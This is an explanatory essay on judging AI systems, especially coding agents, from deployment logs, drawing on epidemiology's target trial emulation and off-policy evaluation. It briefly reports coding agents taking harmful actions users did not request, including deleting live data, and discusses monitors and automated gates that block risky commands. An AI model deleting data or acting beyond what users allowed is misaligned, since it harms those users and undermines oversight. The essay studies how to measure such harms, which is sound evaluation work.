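# Whether AI deployment decisions can rest on logged behavior alone

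## What would it mean to judge a system by its log alone?

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of what people asked a deployed system to do, what it did and what anyone observed afterwards. Developers use these logs to find faults, and now also to help decide whether a new model may replace an old one, or whether an assistant that has done well in one product may move into another. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they judge a drug from insurance claims and patient registries, as they often must because nobody ran an experiment. Much of their method is designed to keep them from drawing wrong conclusions from such records.

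One reason to start with the log is that it is already available, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK*. A live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed, and new tests cost money and may not resemble real use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) stresses that a correct final answer on a test task can also hide a harmful action taken along the way, which only someone who reads the record of the steps will find.

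A log is limited to the things the system did that the software recorded and somebody noticed. It leaves out any accident that the old system never had the chance to cause. How far can a decision to release a system rest on such evidence?

### What a log contains

In the simplest case, each log entry records a context, an action and an outcome, which Taufiq (2024) writes as x, a and y in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. A hospital's log might record a patient's age and history, the treatment, and whether the patient survived. Some logs also store the probability with which the system chose the action. This is useful because AI systems often choose partly at random, so the same request could have led to a different action.

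A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and it gives the probability π(a | x) of each action a in every context x. The logging policy is the one that was running when the log was recorded. Taufiq allows for an analyst who does not know the logging policy. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) studies when a company may replace one dialogue system with another based on logged conversations, and it assumes that the log stores every probability.

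A coding agent, for example, is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Before each command, it can ask the user for permission or act directly. Its policy includes a rule for when to ask, such as before every command, only before commands that delete something, or whenever a coin lands heads. The context of a log entry is the user's request, the files and the steps so far. The action is the command and whether the agent asked first. The outcome might be that the tests passed, a server went down or the user reversed the change.

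Much that matters never reaches the log. A user may approve a risky command because she has a backup, but the software doesn't record that reason. A deleted table may come to light a week later in another company's system. The log's fields also depend on what its designers thought worth keeping. Zhao and colleagues give the case of a log that records whether a session did harm but not at which step. Suppose the developer wants a stricter check that would have halted the session halfway. The check would have prevented the harm only if the harm came after the halt. The log doesn't show whether it did, and collecting more sessions logged this way does not help.

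A log can also omit whole areas of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, the business version of ChatGPT, outside software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The researchers say their estimates best represent this filtered set of conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see even these conversations because they are private.

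### Four decisions

Developers ask logs to support at least four decisions. One is whether to keep a system in use. The company looks at last month's sessions, counts the incidents and asks whether it can live with that number. Here the log is direct evidence, since it describes the same system doing the same work. Harms may have escaped notice, and next month may differ from last month, but nobody has to imagine a different system. (That changes if the company asks whether users would have been better off without the agent. It then needs to know what they would have done instead.)

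The other decisions all concern a candidate system, which is either a new system or a new use of an old one. When a developer widens the use of a system, the model can stay the same while the people and tasks change. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, by default, its coding agent would stop asking most individual and team subscribers to approve each command and would instead rely on an automated check that blocks commands that look dangerous. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. The safety data it had published were, as it said, specifically for Claude Code.

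Replacing a model with its successor changes the policy itself. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) cited, among much other evidence, a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In the simulation, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison required a simulation because a log of Sol's work contains nothing that Astra did.

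A system's log is least useful as a guide to its behavior when the system gains a new capability, such as access to a tool. If the coding agent has never been able to reach a company's live database, its log contains no commands, safe or harmful, run on one. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent had deleted live data. Users also adapt to new tools, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that past conversations may not reflect how people behave after one is released.

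Even a small change to a system can immediately lead to behavior that its log doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues work through an invented session of four commands, to which a second model, the monitor, has given risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old system ran all four. The developer proposes a gate that refuses anything above 0.94. The new system would handle the first two commands exactly as the log records, but it would refuse the third. If a refusal ends the session, there are no further commands to predict, and the developer only has to decide how bad an unfinished task is. If the agent may try again, the developer can't tell from the log what it would do next, because no gate ever refused the logged agent. In their experiment with an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, 7,200 logged sessions were not enough on their own to decide on either of two such gates.

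Widening, replacing and adding powers therefore raise a causal question, like the one a doctor asks about changing a medication: will new patients do better if we switch? Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that analysts should treat every attempt to judge one policy from another's records as a question of this kind. Sometimes the records and stated assumptions are enough to answer it. When they aren't, someone has to run an experiment or find further assumptions to rely on.

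### What a randomized trial supplies

If the coding agent acted directly in a session, nobody can observe the same session with the agent asking first. Any comparison therefore has to be between groups of sessions, which may differ in other ways. For example, in a hypothetical set of 2,000 sessions, users chose the mode themselves. Some worked on scratch projects, where little can go wrong, and others on live systems.

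| Harmful sessions | Agent asks first | Agent acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch projects | 2 of 200 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Live systems | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All sessions | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Acting directly doubles the risk on both kinds of project. Yet it looks less than half as dangerous in the totals, because users mostly allowed it on projects where there was little to break. The kind of project is a confounder, meaning that it affects both which system people use and whether harm follows.

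A randomized trial removes the problem by assigning the mode at random. If a coin toss decided the mode for each session, both modes would get about 55 percent scratch projects and 45 percent live systems, and the harm rates would be near 5 percent for asking and 10 percent for acting directly. Random assignment also balances, apart from luck, factors nobody recorded, such as the user's skill or tiredness. The sessions in one group can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened in the other group under the other mode.

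Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran such trials on AI agents for *Knowing When to Intervene*. In one, an agent served simulated shop customers. Each time it proposed using a tool, a coin flip determined whether a reviewer checked the action or the software carried it out at once. They write that records of ordinary runs can suggest where a review might help, but cannot by themselves establish that it would.

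Anthropic's evidence for its automated check includes a comparison from logs and a controlled study. The log comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. The automated check was not yet the default, so users had chosen their mode. In the invented table, that choice alone produces a similar gap, though the gap in Anthropic's logs may well be real. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's percentage would fall with no change in the harm done.

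The controlled study avoids these difficulties. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and swapped one permission request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89 percent). Because both faced the same commands, a difference in the work cannot explain the result. The study's weakness is that the testers were not guarding their own code, and owners might look harder.

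Trials can be expensive, slow or unethical, as Taufiq notes, and a trial of a dangerous agent endangers some of its users. Epidemiologists who cannot run a trial often describe the one they would have liked to run and then imitate it with existing records, an approach called target trial emulation.

### Three assumptions in place of the coin

Drawing a causal conclusion from records requires three assumptions. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), experiments usually satisfy them by design, but researchers using observational data have to argue for them.

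The action must be well defined, a condition epidemiologists call consistency. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* gives the example of patients who all count as treated although they started at different times and took different doses for different periods, which makes it unclear what the effect of "the treatment" would be. "The user approves each command" is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers both people who read every command and people who approve without looking. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, by Anthropic's count, and about half of those who work from the command line have written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission request.

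The compared groups must also be alike once the analyst has taken the recorded factors into account. In the table above, the analyst can do this by comparing the modes within each row, which works if the kind of project is the only relevant difference and the log includes it. In medicine, Taufiq explains, the assumption means that the data include all the information clinicians use to decide on treatment. If programmers switch to manual approval whenever something feels wrong, and the log doesn't record that feeling, then even the comparison within rows will mislead. AI developers can be better placed than epidemiologists here. If the agent's own software, rather than the user, decides when to ask for approval, and it uses only inputs that the log stores, then the log contains the reasons for each choice.

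Finally, there must be overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity. In any given situation, the old system must at least sometimes have done whatever the candidate system may do there. If no user had ever let the agent act directly on a live system, one cell of the table would be empty, and no method could fill it from the log. According to Wang, a company that wants its log to guarantee that a candidate is better than the current system must assume the worst possible result for every action that the candidate would take and the log lacks. The company gets its guarantee only if the candidate still comes out ahead, so a candidate that really is better may never get one. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) propose filling the gaps with a limited number of new test runs, aimed at situations that matter for judging the candidate and that the log covers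 thinly.

A developer can look for gaps in overlap by counting, but the other assumptions are harder to check. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cautions that statistical tests usually cannot establish whether such assumptions hold, so researchers have to justify them using theory and their knowledge of how the data were produced.

### Counting, reweighting and replaying

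Analysts use logs in three ways. The first is to count harms. A grader, who may be a person or another model, labels each logged session as harmful or not, which gives a rate of harmful sessions for the system that produced the log. Anthropic's figures for flagged sessions come from this kind of count. A good count may be all that the company needs to decide to keep a system in use.

Reweighting uses the log to estimate how a policy that has not yet run would have performed. Suppose the old coding agent acted directly one time in ten, at random, and asked for permission the rest of the time, while the candidate would act directly half the time. The analyst counts each logged direct action five times (0.5 divided by 0.1) and each logged request for permission a little more than half a time (0.5 divided by 0.9). The average outcome in the reweighted log is the estimate for the candidate. This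 family of methods is called off-policy evaluation. It uses outcomes that happened to real users, but it depends on all three assumptions, and reweighting cannot provide data on actions that the old agent never took.

Replaying logged conversations gets around that last obstacle. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's final reply and has the candidate model write a new one, a technique it calls deployment simulation. This shows the candidate's own behavior, including things its predecessor never did. The new reply has no real consequences, though. If the candidate coding agent, put back into an old session, proposes to delete a folder that the old agent left alone, a grader can call the command reckless, but the log doesn't record what the user would have lost.

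## How can records be made to imitate a randomized trial?

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent does more harm in autonomous mode, where it runs commands without asking, than when users approve each one. It could randomly assign autonomous mode to half of a few thousand accounts and count incidents for a month. If it has only last year's log, it can write a detailed plan for that trial and search the log for accounts that happened to do what the plan would have required. Hernán and Robins (2016) describe this method for medicine in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, and it is called target trial emulation. If the imitation succeeds, the company gets the same answer from the records as it would have from the trial, apart from chance.

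Writing down an experiment helps even if nobody will run it, because researchers who go straight to the records often compare groups that no experiment could have produced. For example, they might compare people who have already taken a drug for years with people who never took it, but that comparison doesn't show whether a new patient should start.

### The protocol, part by part

A trial's protocol specifies who may take part, what they will do and how the researchers will count the results before anyone enrolls. Hernán and Robins use the example of a trial testing the effect of estrogen and progestin hormone therapy after menopause on breast cancer. The table puts their protocol beside an invented one for the coding agent.

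| Part | Hormone therapy and breast cancer | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past two years | Accounts at least 60 days old that have never used autonomous mode and had no incident in the past 30 days |
| Strategies compared | Start estrogen plus progestin and stay on it unless certain illnesses occur, or take no hormones | Turn on autonomous mode and leave it on for 30 days, or keep approving every command |
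| Assignment | Random in the trial; in the records, adjustment for whatever influenced the choice | The same, adjusting for the kind of project, past use and the user's experience |
| Time zero | The day the woman starts therapy, or a day on which she qualified and did not start | The day the account turns the mode on, or a day on which it qualified and did not |
| Follow-up | Until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | Until the first incident, closure of the account or 30 days |
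| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist | Lost data or an interrupted service, confirmed by a reviewer |
| Contrast | Effect of being assigned to a strategy; effect of following it | Effect of turning the mode on; effect of keeping it on |
| Analysis | Compare five-year risks, adjusting for reasons to stop therapy or drop out | Compare 30-day risks, adjusting for reasons to switch back or close the account |

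Eligibility must depend only on facts known at time zero. A trial cannot enroll women based on whether they will take hormones in the next five years, so an emulation must not select them that way either. This mistake is easy to make with logs. Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions is an example, because no trial could enroll sessions based on whether a safety system would later flag them.

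Records may also lack a fact that the trial would have used. An insurance database may contain the bill for a mammogram but not the result. Researchers then can't exclude women with calcifications in the breast, and they have to decide whether a trial that includes such women would still interest them. A coding log might show that a project connects to a database, but not whether real customers depend on it. Other records stop early, perhaps because a woman changed her insurer. Researchers can't delete her for that reason. They count her up to the last date they have, which epidemiologists call censoring, and adjust if the people who disappear differ from those who stay. Closed accounts should be treated the same way, particularly since an owner may have left because of something the agent did.

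The strategies must be things somebody could do. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, gives body mass index as a case where researchers often overlook this. Many studies estimate how a lower index affects patients, but a patient can lower it through diet, surgery or a drug, and these may affect survival differently. "Less autonomy" is just as vague for an agent. A developer can require approvals, block certain commands or take away a tool, and each of these would need its own comparison.

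Random assignment is the hardest part of the protocol to imitate. The analyst has to adjust for every confounder, and it helps to ask which differences random assignment would have balanced. Fu considers a comparison of kidneys from living and deceased donors. If patients were randomly assigned one kind or the other, the recipients in the two groups would be alike. The donors would still differ, because the possibly poorer quality of a deceased donor's kidney is part of the treatment. The analyst should therefore adjust for the recipients' characteristics but not the donors'. For the coding agent, the analyst should adjust for the user's experience and the kind of project, but not for the number of commands the agent runs per hour after the switch, since running more commands may be how autonomous mode causes harm.

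Outcomes can also be mismeasured. The code for breast cancer in a claims database can mean that a doctor diagnosed it, or only that a doctor suspected it and ordered a test, so somebody has to check a sample of codes against medical records. Doctors who know that a woman takes hormones may also look harder for cancer, and would then find more of it even if the hormones had no effect. With the coding agent, wrong deletions could instead be undercounted in autonomous mode, because a user who approves each command may notice one at once, while a user in autonomous mode may never find out. Hernán and Robins make an exception for outcomes that an independent source records regardless of treatment, such as deaths in a national registry. An outage recorded by separate monitoring software would be similar.

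Finally, people don't always stick to a strategy. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whatever people do afterwards, while the per-protocol effect is the effect of following it throughout. A company that plans to make autonomous mode the default may care more about something like the intention-to-treat effect, since its users will remain free to switch back. To estimate the per-protocol effect, the analyst also needs to know why accounts switched back. If many did so after a near miss, the accounts that kept the mode on will tend to be those that didn't have one.

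Hernán and Robins expect researchers to rewrite the protocol several times as they learn what the data can support. Researchers can rarely imitate the trial they most wanted, so they settle for the closest one the records allow.

### Long-term users and hormone therapy

In 1996, the evidence that hormone therapy protected women's hearts looked strong. *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease* (Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues, 1996) reported on 59,337 American nurses who were followed for up to 16 years and asked about their hormone use every two years. After adjustment for other risk factors, women who took estrogen with progestin had 0.39 times the risk of major coronary heart disease of women who took no hormones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

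The Women's Health Initiative then tested the hormones in a randomized trial of 16,608 women. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio of 1.24 for women assigned to the hormones. A hazard ratio divides the rate of new cases in one group by the rate in the other, counting only people who have not yet had the disease, so a figure above 1 here means more heart disease with the hormones. In the first year the ratio was 1.81. The absolute difference was small, with 39 cases per 10,000 women per year on the hormones and 33 without them, but the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping early because the therapy's overall risks exceeded its benefits.

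The early peak helps explain how the first study could go wrong. If a drug causes heart attacks mainly soon after people start taking it, the most vulnerable users have theirs early and drop out of the group. A study that begins with current users therefore misses many of the people the drug harmed, and the long-term users it includes have already come through the dangerous period. Epidemiologists call the resulting error prevalent-user bias.

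Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, returned to the same cohort of nurses and compared women who had just started the hormones with eligible women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up, which reproduces the early harm found in the trial and removes the apparent protection. The agreement is only approximate, because the interval around 1.42 runs from 0.92 to 2.20, which includes no effect, and 0.96 is still below the trial's 1.24. Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining discrepancy to the length of follow-up and to how long before the study the women had reached menopause. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, and both intervals included 1.

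An analysis can also keep long-term users if it accounts for how long they have been treated. The commentary *Point* describes one such analysis, of a second, non-randomized group of women in the Women's Health Initiative. It separated current users by how long they had been taking hormones when they enrolled, and its results for heart disease were consistent with the trial's.

The same bias could arise with the coding agent. Suppose 1,000 accounts turn on autonomous mode. In 100 of them the agent can reach passwords to live systems, and all of these have an incident within a month and go back to approvals. The other 900 have a 2 percent risk each month and keep the mode on. Accounts that approve every command have a 4 percent risk each month. An analyst who looks at current users in the second month finds a 2 percent risk with autonomous mode and 4 percent with approvals, and concludes that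 autonomous mode halves the risk. If the analyst instead counts from the day of the switch, 118 of the 1,000 accounts have an incident in the first month. That is 11.8 percent, almost three times the risk with approvals. A company deciding whether to offer the mode to new accounts needs the second comparison.

### Immortal time

Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain a subtler error by asking whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. Suppose a researcher matches each winner with a colleague who published similar work at the same time, and measures how long both lived after publication. The prize often comes many years later, and anyone who died in the meantime could not become a winner. Winners must therefore have survived from publication until the prize, a requirement that doesn't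 apply to their colleagues. Epidemiologists call this period immortal time. It would make the winners look longer-lived even if the prize had no effect on how long they lived.

The error in this case comes from using later information to sort people into groups. Medical studies make the same error whenever they define the treated group by what patients took later. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical study of daily aspirin after colon cancer surgery, which counts patients as aspirin users once they have filled three prescriptions. If filling three prescriptions takes at least a year, nobody in the aspirin group can die in the first year.

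Immortal time can also arise when researchers use later information to choose who is in the study. In the Nobel example, the researcher might exclude everyone who died before 75 but still count survival from publication, so that nobody in either group can die before 75. If the prize prolongs life, some frail winners reach 75 only because of it, while their frail colleagues die earlier and are excluded. The winners who remain are therefore less healthy than the colleagues who remain, and the prize appears to prolong life less than it does. If the prize has no effect on survival, this selection causes no bias. A software company makes the same selection when it keeps only accounts that were still active after three months.

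According to Yang and colleagues, deleting the immortal time, for instance by counting winners from the day of the prize and their colleagues from the day of publication, removes only part of the winners' advantage, because the winners are still people who were healthy enough to live until the award. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* adds that time zero must match across the whole study. The dates can look aligned within each group even when the two groups qualified at different stages.

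Choosing the dates can go wrong even with a two-dose vaccine. Hubbard (2024), in *Target Trial Emulation Potential and Pitfalls*, considers a comparison of Covid-19 vaccines among American veterans. If researchers sorted people by the second dose but started follow-up at the first, they would create immortal time. If they sorted by the first dose and started follow-up at the second, they would leave out everyone who never came back for it.

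These errors are common. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75 percent had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned dates. Fu cites another review that found immortal time in 57 percent of studies and prevalent-user bias in 44 percent.

The difference they make is clearest when someone analyzes the same records both ways. *Causal analyses with target trial emulation for real-world evidence* (Kuehne, Arvandi and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 1,582 American women whose ovarian cancer had progressed after surgery and a first course of chemotherapy. It examined whether a second course prolonged life. A randomized trial had already compared starting that course at once with waiting for symptoms or other clinical signs, and found no difference in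 survival.

| Comparison of second-course chemotherapy | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Ever treated against never treated | 0.56 |
| The same, adjusted for age and other factors at the start | 0.51 |
| Time on or after treatment against time before or without it | 1.41 |
| Treated within six weeks against never, as an emulated trial | 1.38 |
| Treated within six weeks against treated later or never | 1.26 |
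| The same, with the women weighted to resemble the trial's patients | 1.12 |
| Randomized trial | 1.01 |

The naive comparison suggested that chemotherapy cut the death rate almost in half. Much of that apparent benefit came from immortal time, since a woman had to live long enough to get the second course. Standard adjustment for age and similar factors made the result slightly worse. Adjusting for more factors would not correct the timing problem.

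Hansford and colleagues quote 0.56 as the result with the timing error and 1.12 as the result without it, but the table shows that the 1.12 also reflects other changes to the analysis. Correcting the timing alone raised the estimate to 1.41, which makes the treatment look harmful. Kuehne and colleagues expected some error in that direction because the records lacked scans and symptoms, which probably influenced who got the drugs. The estimate came close to the trial's only after they also compared the same strategies as the trial, in a similar mix of patients.

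### Ten thousand accounts

A company could easily make the same error on its dashboard. In an invented example, 10,000 accounts begin by approving every command, and 1,000 of them have an incident in the first month. The company offers autonomous mode only to accounts with a clean record, and a randomly chosen half of the remaining 9,000 get it at the start of the second month. The mode has no effect on safety, and each group of 4,500 has 450 incidents in the second month.

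An analyst now sorts the accounts by whether they ever had autonomous mode and counts incidents from day one.

| | Autonomous mode | Approvals only |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever autonomous", counted from day one | 450 of 4,500 (10%) | 1,450 of 5,500 (26.4%) |
| Counted from the start of month two | 450 of 4,500 (10%) | 450 of 4,500 (10%) |

On the first count, a mode that does nothing appears to prevent more than half of all incidents. The 1,000 accounts with an early incident could never have entered the autonomous group, so all their incidents count against approvals. More data would not help, because ten million accounts would give the same 26.4 percent with a much narrower confidence interval.

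Moving time zero to the start of the second month solves the problem, because on that day every account in the comparison is eligible, has its mode and begins to be at risk. Another solution is to count months instead of accounts, assigning each month to the mode the account was in at the time. There are then 1,450 incidents in 14,500 account-months under approvals (10,000 in the first month and 4,500 in the second) and 450 in 4,500 under autonomous mode, a rate of 10 percent for each. Kuehne and colleagues used this kind of calculation to get their 1.41.

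### Copies of the same patient

Choosing a better time zero works if researchers can tell at that moment which strategy each person is following, but often they can't. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of elderly patients with lung cancer that compared surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery. On the day of diagnosis, almost every patient fits both strategies. If the researchers use what happened later to put everyone who had an operation in the surgery group, all the patients who died while waiting for surgery are counted in the no-surgery group.

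The clone-censor-weight method avoids using later events to assign patients to groups. The analyst makes two copies of each patient's record and puts one in each group. A copy leaves its group when the patient stops following that group's strategy. The no-surgery copy leaves on the day of an operation, and the surgery copy leaves at six months if there has been none. If a patient dies in the second month without an operation, the death counts once in each group. The analyst gives more weight to the copies that remain, so that they stand in for similar ones that have left. Each copy's weight is one divided by the estimated probability that a similar patient would still be following the strategy.

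In the example with 10,000 accounts, the strategies might be "switch to autonomous mode in the second month if there has been no incident" and "never switch". Both groups start with copies of all 10,000 accounts and have the same 1,000 incidents in the first month. Each group then loses the 4,500 copies that don't follow its strategy. The 4,500 that remain had a one-in-two chance of staying, so each counts double, and their 450 incidents count as 900. The risk over two months is 1,900 in 10,000, or 19 percent, under either strategy.

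The weights matter more when the switch isn't random. Suppose half of the 9,000 accounts keep backups and have a 5 percent risk in the second month, while the other half don't and have a 15 percent risk, whatever the mode. Suppose 80 percent of the accounts with backups turn on autonomous mode, but only 20 percent of those without backups do. The autonomous group then has 3,600 accounts with backups and 900 without, and 315 incidents, or 7 percent. The group that keeps approving has 585, or 13 percent. With weights, each autonomous account with backups counts 1.25 times (1 divided by 0.8), and each one without counts five times (1 divided by 0.2). The 315 incidents become 900 in a weighted total of 9,000 accounts. The same calculation gives 900 for the other group, so both are back at 10 percent for the month.

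Hansford and colleagues describe a case in which this method changed the answer. Earlier studies of colon cancer had grouped patients by how long they took chemotherapy, but patients who died early could not complete a long course. Analyzed that way, one set of records gave a hazard ratio of 3.33 for the shorter course, as if it more than tripled the death rate. With copies, censoring and weights, this apparent harm disappeared and the ratio was 0.96, the same as in a randomized trial. The exact match is partly luck, since the interval around the emulated figure ran from 0.43 to 2.14.

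With this method, both groups begin with the same people, so the analyst can estimate the effect of following a strategy but not the effect of merely being assigned to it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the weights, and therefore on whether the records show why people departed from a strategy.

It also suits rules with a threshold, which are common in AI safety. The aspirin paper's medical example compares starting an anemia drug when a patient's hemoglobin falls below 10 grams per deciliter with starting the drug when hemoglobin falls below 11. A patient whose level never falls below 11 fits both rules. Similarly, a company might compare a gate that refuses commands with a risk score above 0.90 to one that refuses only those above 0.94. A session whose scores all stay below 0.90 fits both gates, so it goes into both groups. A session in which the agent ran a command scored 0.92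 leaves the stricter group at that point. Overlap is still needed, so the log must contain some sessions in which a gate refused a command scored between 0.90 and 0.94.

### A new trial every month

An account may qualify for a trial on many days. In 2016 Hernán and colleagues gave the example of a woman who first qualifies for a trial of hormone therapy at 52, never takes hormones and develops breast cancer at 62. She was eligible in each of the 120 months in between. Researchers could use any one of those months as her time zero, as long as they pick it without looking at what happened later, but using only one wastes most of the data.

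Sequential emulation builds a series of trials from the same records, and a person can enter each one for which they qualify. For example, the analyst starts a trial on the first of January and admits everyone who qualifies that day. Those who begin treatment that month form one group and the rest form the other, and the analyst counts outcomes in both groups from the same date. In February the analyst starts another trial with everyone who still qualifies, and so on through the records, then pools the results.

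An account that qualifies from January and turns on autonomous mode in April belongs to the approvals group in the trials that start in January, February and March, and to the autonomous group in the April trial. From May it doesn't qualify, because it is no longer a new user. The analyst can keep its January entry in the approvals group after April, which gives a version of the intention-to-treat effect but blurs the comparison, because the account is by then running autonomously. Alternatively, the analyst can censor that entry in April and reweight the others. Either way, the account appears several times, so the analyst must allow for the repetition when estimating the result's precision.

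The Swedish study *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* used sequential emulation on a national scale. Its trials had more than 50 million entries in total, many of them repeat entries by the same women. Women who did not start hormones contributed 101 million years of follow-up, and those who started contributed about 154,000. All the comparisons therefore depended on 664 cardiovascular events among the starters. A developer with a billion logged sessions can have similarly little evidence about a mode that only a few thousand of them used.

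This design also overturned a claim about statins, the cholesterol drugs. Hansford and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which people who took statins for more than four years had about a quarter of the odds of lung cancer of people who took none. That analysis included people who were already taking the drugs, which introduced prevalent-user bias, and grouped them by how long they eventually took them, which introduced immortal time bias. A sequential emulation that compared people who started statins with people who did not found a hazard ratio of 1.02 for cancer, in line with randomized trials.

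If nearly everyone already uses a treatment, too few people are left to study the effect of starting it. The aspirin paper's remedy is to emulate a trial that compares stopping with continuing. This would be the natural design for an agent whose autonomous mode is on by default, because the log would hold few accounts that turned it on but might hold many that turned it off. The effect of stopping need not be the reverse of the effect of starting, since users who have had the mode on for months may have adapted to it.

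### What good timing leaves unsolved

A well-chosen time zero does not remove confounding. If the log in the example above contained no information about backups, an analyst who aligned every date correctly would still find 7 percent against 13. Hansford and colleagues state that emulation removes neither confounding nor measurement error.

Fu argues that timing errors often do more damage than confounding, and Kuehne and colleagues found the same in their ovarian cancer data. This is a good reason to fix timing errors first, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining bias will be small. That is especially true for AI systems, because a coding log may reveal less about a user's reasons than a medical record does about a doctor's.

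Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that the word "emulation" suggests a closer likeness to a trial than records can provide, because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. Vart accepts that the approach has improved study design, but objects to what readers will infer from the name. The criticism seems fair, since a company that announced an "emulated trial" of its new agent would probably sound as though it had done an experiment.

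Clear reporting is a partial answer. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 such studies and found that they often left out information needed to judge the emulation. In 2025 an international group published the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist of the minimum such a study should report. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* explains that the checklist covers emulations of trials that randomize individuals to parallel groups, with adjustment for confounders measured at the start. In *Raising the bar for causal inference*, Lumbard (2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* would ask that new submissions follow it. The checklist does not measure quality, since a study can fully report a poor design. Even so, if an AI developer reported who was eligible, when follow-up began and what determined each account's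 group, outsiders could find most of the errors described above.

Emulation also depends on overlap, so a company can use it to compare two modes of an agent that both have users, or to check whether existing customers fared better after adopting a tool. The company cannot use it to compare the current model with a successor that no customer has tried.

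## How is a new system's harm rate estimated from an old system's log?

A candidate system that no customer has tried will often do the same things as the old one, but in different proportions. When it does, off-policy evaluation can estimate its harm rate by reweighting the old log.

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 cases in which its coding agent was about to run a command. The agent's software chose at random whether to ask the user first or act directly, and it acted directly 10 percent of the time. The company is now considering a candidate that would act directly 80 percent of the time.

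| | Logged cases | Harms | Harm rate | Old system's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Asks first | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |

The old system caused harm in 29 cases, or 0.29 percent. That figure is a poor estimate of the candidate's harm rate, because the candidate would take the riskier action eight times as often.

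### Reweighting the log

Let π₀ be the logging policy and π₁ the candidate's policy. Let p(x) be the share of cases with context x, and h(x, a) the chance of harm when a system takes action a in that context. The candidate's harm rate is a sum over all contexts and actions:

V(π₁) = Σ p(x) π₁(a | x) h(x, a)

The log contains actions in the proportions of π₀, so a plain average of its outcomes gives V(π₀). But multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(a | x) changes nothing:

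V(π₁) = Σ p(x) π₀(a | x) × [π₁(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × h(x, a)

This is an average over cases like those in the log, with each one multiplied by the ratio in brackets, its importance weight w. The analyst can therefore estimate the candidate's harm rate from n logged cases, where y is 1 if harm followed and 0 if not:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ

For the coding agent, this is (8 × 20 + 0.22 × 9) / 10,000, or 1.62 percent, more than five times the old rate.

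The estimate is correct on average if the recorded probabilities are right, there is overlap, and the mix of requests and the consequences of each action stay the same after the switch. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that standard off-policy evaluation also assumes no hidden confounding. That assumption holds here because the software chose at random.

Luck can still distort the result. Suppose the software had happened to act directly 1,050 times, with 21 harms, and had asked 8,950 times, with 9 harms. The formula would give 1.70 percent, even though each action's harm rate is almost unchanged. The weights would add up to about 10,389 instead of 10,000. The self-normalized estimate divides by this sum instead of the number of cases, which would give 1.64 percent. It needs the same assumptions as the plain version and is slightly biased in small logs, but it usually varies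 less and, unlike the plain version, can never give a harm rate above 100 percent. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) found a severe problem with the usual estimator when systems are trained on their own logs, and proposed the self-normalized one for that setting.

### How much evidence is left

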